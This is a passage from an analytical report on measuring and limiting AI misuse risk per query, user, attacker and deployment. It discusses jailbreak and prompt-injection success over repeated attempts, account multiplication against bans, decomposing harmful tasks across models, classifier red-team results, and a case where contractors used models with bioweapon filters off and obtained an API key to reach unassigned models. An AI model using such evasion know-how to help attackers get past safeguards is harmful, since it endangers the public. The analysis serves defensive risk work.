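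A person's chance of encountering at least one harmful output is at most the sum of the chances for each query, and privacy losses add up in a similar way. A developer could therefore treat a yearly limit on that chance as a budget, with each query using part of it. But a privacy engineer chooses the noise and so knows the loss in advance, while a chatbot developer can only estimate the chance of failure. Cutting off a user in crisis because the budget had run out could also cause harm.

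Harm doesn't add up the way privacy loss does. Ten flattering answers may do more than ten times the damage of one, or a good answer may undo a bad one. In some conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated, the chatbot's behavior became more concerning and then recovered. The harm also varies from person to person. A given ε sets the same bound on privacy loss for everyone, but an answer that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone with psychosis.

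### Accounts, tracking and the vulnerable few

Developers see accounts rather than people, and one person may have several accounts, or a family may share one. Someone who divides their use equally among three accounts looks like three people, each with a third of the risk.

Protections for teenagers show how hard it is to act on what an account reveals. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards when users give an age from 13 to 17 or when its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about dangerous chats. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered any, according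 to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to work and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. If the alerts do depend on a long history, new accounts have weaker protection.

Supporters of per-user limits can answer that risk per account, with a margin for people who have several accounts, still estimates risk per person better than a per-query rate does. Most people who are not trying to evade safeguards have little reason to spread their chats over many accounts. A developer could also measure risk per person among volunteers who share their full chat histories, as participants did in the study by Moore and colleagues.

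Privacy is a more serious objection, because a record of someone's state of mind over several months is highly sensitive. Human review is intrusive and may come too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

OpenAI's partial solution is to keep short notes about earlier warning signs, which it calls safety summaries. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In its tests of risks spread over several conversations, the update that introduced them improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contained mistakes about people in distress. A company could also publish statistics on risk per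 user with user-level differential privacy. That would protect people from readers of the statistics, but the company would still hold their histories.

A limit on users' average risk could also fail to protect a few vulnerable people. Suppose that 998 of 1,000 users each have a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm in a year, while the other two each have a one-in-100 chance. The average is about one in 48,000, which would satisfy a limit of one in 10,000 even though two people face 100 times that limit.

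A developer could instead require that nearly all users stay below the limit, but that share would have to be very high. According to OpenAI's figures, 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a limit that covered 99.9% of users could still leave out two-thirds of that group. Separate limits for vulnerable groups would avoid this problem, but they are easier to apply to teenagers, who can state their age, than to adults with psychosis, whose condition the developer would have to infer from private conversations.

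## The case for limits per attacker

An average over all users also hides threat actors, the few people who want the model's help to harm others. When the model refuses, they can reword the request, try again later, open another account or look for a method that worked for someone else. Supporters of per-attacker limits argue that severe misuse comes mainly from people who persist in this way. They want developers to limit the chance that a threat actor succeeds with a given amount of effort, because the model's failure rate on ordinary traffic is a poor estimate of it.

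Suppose ten attackers each send 1,000 queries a day to a service that receives a billion, and 1% of their attempts succeed. They get 100 harmful answers a day, so the service fails on one query in ten million. If ordinary use then doubles, the failure rate falls to one in 20 million, even though the attackers still get 100 harmful answers a day.

Anthropic found that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, so they can't show what share of all misuse comes from such actors.

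A per-attacker guarantee has to describe the attacker as well as the harm. A hypothetical guarantee might be "With 95% confidence, a person with a science degree, ten accounts and 200 hours has at most a 1% chance of getting detailed answers to most of the questions in a weapons project." The 1% limit would not apply to a trained virologist or to someone with 1,000 accounts.

### Retries and bans

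Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and p never changes, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is the same formula as for a whole deployment, except that k counts one person's attempts instead of everybody's queries. At p = 0.0001, an attacker has a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 attempts, which a program making one attempt a minute would complete in under five days.

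Bans change this. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the developer bans the account with probability d. Let s be the chance that an attacker succeeds with a given account before it is banned. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the first attempt fails but the account survives, and the attacker's chance of success is still s. Therefore s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s, which gives s = p/(p + d − pd). Since pd is tiny, s is about p/(p + d).

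With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.1, one account has a 0.1% chance of success, and an attacker needs about 700 accounts for a 50% chance. The table gives the results for other values of d.

| Chance of a ban per failed attempt | Average attempts per account | Chance that one account succeeds | Accounts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.99% | about 70 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% | about 700 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.02% | about 3,500 |

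In every row the attacker makes about 6,900 attempts in total, as many as without bans. Bans therefore work by forcing the attacker to use more accounts, and how well they work depends on how hard accounts are to get. If opening one takes ten minutes, 700 accounts take almost 117 hours. If a developer requires a verified identity for each, most attackers could never get that many. Likewise, 700 attackers with one account each have an even chance that at least one succeeds, so a low risk per attacker limits the risk to the public only if there are few attackers.

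Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p and d stay constant. Real attackers learn from refusals, which can raise p and lower d. Someone who publishes a working method raises p for everyone else. But small variations on a bad idea may all fail together, so the formula overstates the attacker's chance. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a criminal who used a stolen API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, for roughly three weeks. Cancelling such a key does the attacker little harm and cuts off the legitimate owner.

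### Measured success over repeated attempts

Some of the best published figures on retries concern prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in material it reads. The security firm Gray Swan tested strong attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column below shows the rates the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate.

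| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The single-attempt rate alone greatly underestimates how often a patient attacker would succeed, while the formula overestimates it. A likely reason for the slower growth is that almost every attack failed in some of the tested situations, while attacks quickly succeeded in others.

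Results also depend on where the model is working. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

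Few developers publish such figures. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. These attacks come from outsiders trying to hijack someone else's assistant. Developers have built separate safeguards for users who want help with weapons, so the rates do not apply to those users.

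### Why developers count universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals acquire and use such weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. The company rejected stricter readings, under which it would have to guard against every path to harm or make its safeguards 100% effective. It set no numerical target because it saw no solid real-world statistics from which to derive one.

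Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need weeks or months for such a project and would have to consult the model dozens of times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for this help to be dangerous, the answers must be detailed, cover the vast majority of the steps where the person needs guidance, and be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them. One lucky answer does not meet these conditions, but a universal jailbreak can, because it works across most harmful requests in a domain and the attacker can reuse it.

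Sharma, Tong and colleagues illustrate the difference by modeling a scientific project as a series of independent steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets only partial information. If a project needed detailed answers at all ten steps, the chance of getting them would be 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a method that works at one step will probably work at the next.

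This is why Anthropic counts reusable methods and the hours people need to find them, rather than harmful outputs. The choice assumes that an attacker would need help throughout a long project. The company acknowledges that a person might instead get a complete plan in one session and carry it out alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats this doubt and says the company would be less confident in its safeguards if short sessions turned out to be enough.

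Governments may also take a narrower jailbreak seriously. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Anthropic restored the model with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 69 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

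Anthropic observed at the time that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale takes into account a jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes attackers beyond their existing abilities, how much work they need to do to turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

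Anthropic's main defense against universal jailbreaks is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. To test a prototype, Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

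About 183 people took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Red teamers answered the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four, so the result depends on which answers a real attacker would need. The prototype was also too strict for real use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested that one with automated attacks.

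In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-protected model for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work by 339 people, all of whom got past at least the first of eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

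Participants succeeded four times in 300,000 chats and 3,700 hours, or once per 75,000 chats and once per 925 hours. Yet the four who succeeded needed an average of about 50 hours each, and at least 33, according to Anthropic's safeguards report. A limit based on the average participant would therefore make the classifiers look far stronger than they were against the most skilled participants.

The test conditions favored the attackers in some ways. An automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who triggered them repeatedly. The successful answers earned about 69% as many points across the eight questions as an unprotected model's answers, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question. However,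 a well-funded group could spend much longer than 50 hours.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the safeguard. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per 1,000 queries |
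|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Classifier that judges question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

On the previous generation, red teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found one on the next version, after 100 hours, and none on the last two versions. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

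The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production version were no better than the previous generation, red teamers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The tests also differed in their questions and payments, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic continues the search through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and it noted that the maximum came to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. By February 2026 the maximum had risen to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month were taking part, according to the *Risk Report*. Participants use accounts that Anthropic monitors to try to get answers to eight biological questions, and the company can train its classifiers on their attempts.

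A bounty gives a rough idea of what a jailbreak costs to find, as long as nobody else pays more. Anthropic therefore hires firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks. If criminals offered $100,000, fewer people who found jailbreaks would report them to Anthropic, and a month with few reports would be weaker evidence of safety.

In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The *Risk Report* states that Anthropic had learned of no such public jailbreaks since introducing the classifiers in May 2025. Red teamers had found some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though more slowly than it had hoped. How long a fix takes matters a great deal for a patient attacker. At one day in ten, a 90-day project would include nine days with a working jailbreak, and the attacker could send dozens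 of queries on any of them.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. If someone can put harmful help together from answers that are each harmless, no single answer counts as a failure or leads to a ban. Then p and d are both zero, p/(p + d) is undefined, and a count of jailbreaks would not include this kind of misuse.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much more an attacker can infer about a forbidden subject from a model's combined answers. They found that answers to innocuous questions could reveal dangerous knowledge more effectively than ordinary jailbreaks. They proposed capping the total leakage, much like a privacy budget, and showed that this makes the model less useful to everybody else.

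An attacker can also get answers from more than one model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. The pair completed harmful tasks far more often than either model did alone. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built tests in which the attacker spreads harmless-looking requests over many queries. Spreading requests this way helped attackers with tasks that capable models refuse and weaker ones find too hard. Brown and colleagues favor safeguards that take earlier queries into account.

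Testers have since found the problem in a commercial model. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, ten of which used only requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those ten produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers obtained a working attack on a publicly documented flaw, with a less capable model supplying the critical part.

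The 74 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreaks but four working attacks, or one per 18.5 hours. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little to the danger. Testing the weaker model alone, on the same tasks and for the same number of hours, would show whether that is right.

Anthropic seems to have become more cautious about biology. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, it considered it unlikely that an attacker would gain much from seemingly benign questions, because the classifiers are designed to limit such tactics. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. The August update cut these diversions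 by about 85%, but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology.

A broad block leaves the attacker fewer harmless answers to combine, but it also denies answers to doctors, students and drug researchers. This would be much harder to do for programming, where ordinary requests are a large part of what customers pay for.

### Monitoring across queries and accounts

Supporters of per-attacker limits can reply that the objection is a reason to set limits per attacker. An attacker who never sends a harmful query can pass any per-query test, but a developer who looks at all the attacker's queries together may see what they have in common. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to another, are a step toward this kind of review.

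Developers can sometimes link different accounts too, which makes bans more effective. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic used the methods and aims of several apparently separate criminals to conclude that they belonged to the same operation. Suppose an attacker holds accounts in groups of ten, and the developer can ban a whole group when it detects one member. Each group then lasts only as long as a single account did before. At p = 0.0001 and d = 0.1, the attacker needs about 700 groups, or 7,000 accounts, for an even chance.

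False alarms limit how strictly a developer can act against suspected attackers. The production classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real queries. If those flags fell evenly on a service's users, a person who sent ten queries a day would receive almost two flags a year, so a ban after the first flag would eventually remove most customers. Monitoring each user's whole history could be more accurate, but attackers are so rare that most flags could still be wrong. Suppose a monitor catches all ten attackers on a service with 100 million users and wrongly flags one ordinary user in 10,000. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. A developer could use those flags to choose accounts for closer review, but not to ban people automatically.

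Anthropic's experience with monitoring is mixed. In 2025 it planned to search past conversations with more powerful classifiers than it could run in real time. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been actionable enough. Its threat intelligence team still finds and disrupts misuse, and the company shares what it learns with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate.

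Sharing information between companies can help when an attacker divides a project between their services, but not when the second model runs on the attacker's own computer, where no company can see the queries. In that case, a developer's per-attacker limit can cover only what its own model adds to the attacker's abilities, so testers would have to compare attackers who have the model with similar attackers who do not.

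## The case for limits on the total risk of a deployment

The main argument for limiting risk per deployment is that the public bears the total risk from all queries and users. Limits per query or per attacker do not cap that total, because they do not limit how many queries or attackers there are. A biological attack can harm people who have never used the model that helped the attacker, and their risk depends on how many attacks happen overall.

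A fixed per-query failure rate does not limit the total number of failures. At one failure per billion queries, a service that grows from one billion queries a day to five billion goes from 365 failures a year to 1,825 without exceeding its limit. The number of useful answers also grows fivefold, which is why supporters of per-query limits accept the additional failures. But users get the answers and the company gets the revenue, while some of the harm falls on people who get nothing from the service.

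### Dividing a yearly limit into a budget

A developer can turn a yearly limit into an engineering target by dividing it by the expected number of queries a year. The service with 100 million users handles 365 billion queries a year. To limit expected failures to one a year, it would need a failure rate per query 365 times lower than the one in a billion assumed earlier.

| Yearly limit | Highest rate per query | Highest rate if use doubles |
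|---|---|---|
| 365 expected failures | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 1 expected failure | 1 in 365 billion | 1 in 730 billion |
| 1% chance of any failure | 1 in 36 trillion | 1 in 73 trillion |

The developer can also treat the limit as a risk budget and split it between parts of the service. Suppose that 300 billion of the queries come from consumers, 60 billion from business customers, and 5 billion from staff, contractors and approved researchers who use the model with fewer filters. Out of a budget of one expected failure a year, the developer might allot 0.5 to consumers, 0.3 to businesses and 0.1 to the last group, and reserve 0.1 for routes to the model that it has overlooked. The three groups could then have failure rates of up to one in 600 billion, one in 200 billion and one in 50 billion queries. The expected number of failures overall is the sum of the expected numbers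 for each part, even if failures in different parts are related.

How strict a budget is depends on which event it limits. If one harmful output in 1,000 led to an injury, a cap of one expected injury a year would allow 1,000 harmful outputs a year, or one per 365 million queries. The example service would meet that cap at its present failure rate.

### Risk thresholds and risk tolerance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for limits stated in terms of harm. Developers' policies at the time mostly used capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do a certain thing, such as give useful instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead sets limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a model must not raise cybercriminals' likelihood of causing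 a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

Capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society is prepared. Risk thresholds for hacking and for weapons can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can see whether it is directing its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. A company that sets its threshold in advance also cannot decide, after seeing the test results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

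Even so, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base its decisions on whether a model has them. They also warned that a risk threshold gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates.

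*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the organization SaferAI, starts by setting a risk tolerance per unit of time, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can instead limit the probability of a described event. One example allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The period matters because a 10% risk each year means a 65% chance of at least one such event over ten years.

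The framework then links the tolerance to two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model could be, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For a given tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum level of control, and a developer that cannot reach it must halt development until it can. Campos and colleagues suggest having experts choose the hacking tasks so that passing them corresponds to a real-world risk, such as a 10-percentage-point increase in a criminal gang's odds of getting malicious software into a large American company.

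### From attackers to expected deaths

To link a test score to a yearly total, a developer needs a model of how the harm would occur. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one from four factors: the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Analysts first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how a model with given benchmark scores would change each factor. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times, multiplying them each time, to produce a distribution for the total risk.

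*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this method to a novice with basic scientific training who tries to attack civilians with a known biological agent. It divides the attempt into six successive stages. Language models help mainly with the first stage and with the information needed for the third.

The following table uses such a model to estimate deaths, with invented numbers. Each of the six stages has a 30% chance of success without AI, and AI raises that chance to 45% for two of them.

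| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups willing to try | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.073% | 0.164% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 36 | 98 |

AI adds 62 expected deaths a year in this example, although even with AI a successful attack would happen only about once a century. Modest changes to a few factors nearly tripled the total because the factors multiply.

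A limit on the total determines how much of the added risk the safeguards must remove. If society accepted at most 10 added deaths a year, the safeguards would have to remove 84%. If a later model would add 200 deaths a year without safeguards, its safeguards would have to remove 95%. A developer could turn this limit per deployment into a limit per attacker by treating these percentages as the share of attackers that its safeguards must stop. This assumes that added deaths fall in proportion to the number of attackers stopped.

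The errors in the four factors also multiply. Suppose the 90% range for each factor runs from a third of its central estimate to three times that estimate. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range for the product runs from a ninth of its central estimate to nine times that estimate. For the central estimate of 98 deaths, that range is 11 to about 890.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated total risk. All four factors in the models, including the number of attempts and the chance of success, contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. A developer that tracked only attackers' chance of success would therefore miss part of the added risk. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more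 than strong ones. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now.

Anthropic has published rough estimates of the risk from novel biological weapons, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes a well-resourced attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

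The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the risk could be well under a limit of one in 1,000 per decade or far over it. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low. He also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, which the calculation leaves out. It therefore estimates the danger from such weapons in general, not how much Anthropic's models add to it.

### Eleven months without filters

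A developer can also leave part of its own service out of the total. Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not check exchanges on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

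The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers could have found these conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they needed no jailbreak because the blocking was off. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Over roughly the same months, it was offering outsiders tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak.

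After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

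Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning relies on Anthropic's view that an attacker needs help throughout a long project. Mowshowitz doubts that view, since an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. The review's conclusion also depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read almost nothing it had not flagged.

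In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible." In August it retroactively raised that rating to low and admitted that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It also thought other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had before. These labels have no strict definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

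More testing of the classifiers would not have found the gap. Let g be the share of queries that bypass the filters, p₁ the failure rate with filters and p₂ the rate without them. The failure rate for the whole deployment is

(1 − g)p₁ + gp₂.

Red teaming and bug bounties against the classifiers estimate p₁. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise but provides no information about g.

Even a small g can substantially raise the total risk. Suppose 133 million of the example service's 365 billion yearly queries (0.036%) bypass its filters. If the filters stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful answers, and both groups of users ask similar questions, unfiltered queries produce harmful answers 1,000 times as often. With p₁ at one in a billion, the service would produce about 498 harmful answers a year instead of 365. An attacker who knew about the gap would make this worse by sending every dangerous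 question through it.

A check of all recorded traffic would have missed the problem as well, because the flag had also stopped the recording. Anthropic might have caught it by comparing the number of answers its models generated with the number its classifiers checked.

The case supports limits on total risk, because only a total has to include contractors as well as customers. It also shows that a total can be incomplete, since Anthropic's February assessment covered the company's activities as a whole but left out 50,000 people. An estimate of total risk misses any route to harm that nobody listed, which is a reason to keep part of a risk budget in reserve.

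In the same period, a few contractors found another route without filters. They exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed this way for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip.

### Whose total counts

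A limit on total risk could cover one model, one company or the whole industry. A limit per model would be easy to get around, because a company that releases a new model every few months would get a new allowance each time. A limit per company would avoid this, but the public would still face the combined risk from all companies. If ten companies each had a 10% chance per year of enabling an attack on critical infrastructure, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 65% a year. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which implies a limit for the industry that somebody would have to divide among the companies.

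Simple division works badly when companies offer similar models. Suppose five companies have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and any one of the models would give attackers all the help in the invented example above. Together the models add 62 expected deaths a year. But if one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the number of expected deaths would stay the same, so each company could truthfully report that its own model adds none.

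Anthropic's risk reports therefore assess both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, each company's marginal risk is zero and its absolute risk is 62 deaths a year. If four of the five companies then adopted perfect safeguards, the fifth's marginal risk would rise from zero to 62 deaths a year, although its own model had not changed.

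*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the institute where Koessler and colleagues worked, notes that reporting both figures lets Anthropic signal when it considers the risk from the industry unacceptable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the same policy, says the aim is to be candid about the overall risk, including when a model poses absolute risk but adds little marginal risk.

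Either figure can mislead if a company uses it alone as a limit. A marginal limit loosens as competitors become more careless, so the whole industry could become dangerous while every company complies. An absolute limit doesn't loosen in this way, but a company that stops selling its model to comply may prevent no harm. Absolute risk as Anthropic defines it is also hypothetical. The industry's actual risk is higher if competitors with equally capable models have weaker safeguards, and may be lower if few companies have such capable models.

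### Uncertain estimates, uncontrolled use and unequal products

Opponents of total limits point out that estimates of total risk rest mostly on judgment. Few people have attempted a biological attack, and nobody has long-run statistics on attackers who use AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the lack of reliable estimates makes it hard to set a threshold for rare, high-impact events such as chemical or biological attacks. This is presumably why developers more often run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

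But a developer that avoids estimating the total still accepts some level of risk. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set a tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, though most outsiders cannot tell what it is. If a developer publishes an estimate, critics can at least challenge specific assumptions, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's. Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. Safeguards that stop 90% of attackers leave half the added risk of safeguards that stop 80%, whether the risk is 10 deaths a year or 1,000, as long as the attackers who get through are equally dangerous. The method can therefore help a developer choose between safeguards even when nobody trusts the final number.

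A developer also cannot fully control how many people use its model or how many of them want to do harm. A company could meet its limit in January and break it in June just because its product had become popular. However, it can manage growth by admitting new users in stages, restricting risky subjects, or committing in advance to a lower failure rate each time traffic doubles. Ordinary growth may not increase harms that only attackers cause, because it need not bring in more attackers. The number of attackers remains a guess, but estimating the risk to the public from a per-attacker limit requires the same guess.

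Fairness between products is harder to settle. If a regulator capped every service at 200 harmful answers a year, the service with 365 billion queries and a failure rate of one in a billion would break the cap with 365. A small rival with a million queries a year and a failure rate of one in 10,000 would comply with 100, even though its failure rate is 100,000 times higher. If the large service closed and all its users moved to products like the rival's, their queries would produce 36.5 million harmful answers a year.

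A regulator could rule out the rival by also setting a maximum failure rate per query, but the large service would still be over its cap. The regulator could instead set one total for the industry and divide it among services in proportion to use. With a total of 1,000 harmful answers a year and a trillion queries across all companies, every service would have to stay below one failure per billion queries. If the industry's traffic doubled, the permitted rate would halve for everyone. A company would gain nothing by splitting its service into smaller ones, and the public's exposure would stay capped. However, the regulator would need to know every company's traffic, and a careful company would have to improve its safeguards whenever its competitors grew.

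## The units that company policies and laws use now

As of late 2026, company policies and laws use several of these units, often within one document, and very few set a numerical limit on risk. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, two American state laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

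| Document | What it measures risk or harm over | Numerical limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | All covered models on a given date, and each attacker or team | None |
| OpenAI's framework | One incident, and each type of attacker | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Expected harm that a model's capabilities add, over no stated period | None |
| xAI's framework | Queries in a test set | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, and fewer than 1 in 2 responses dishonest |
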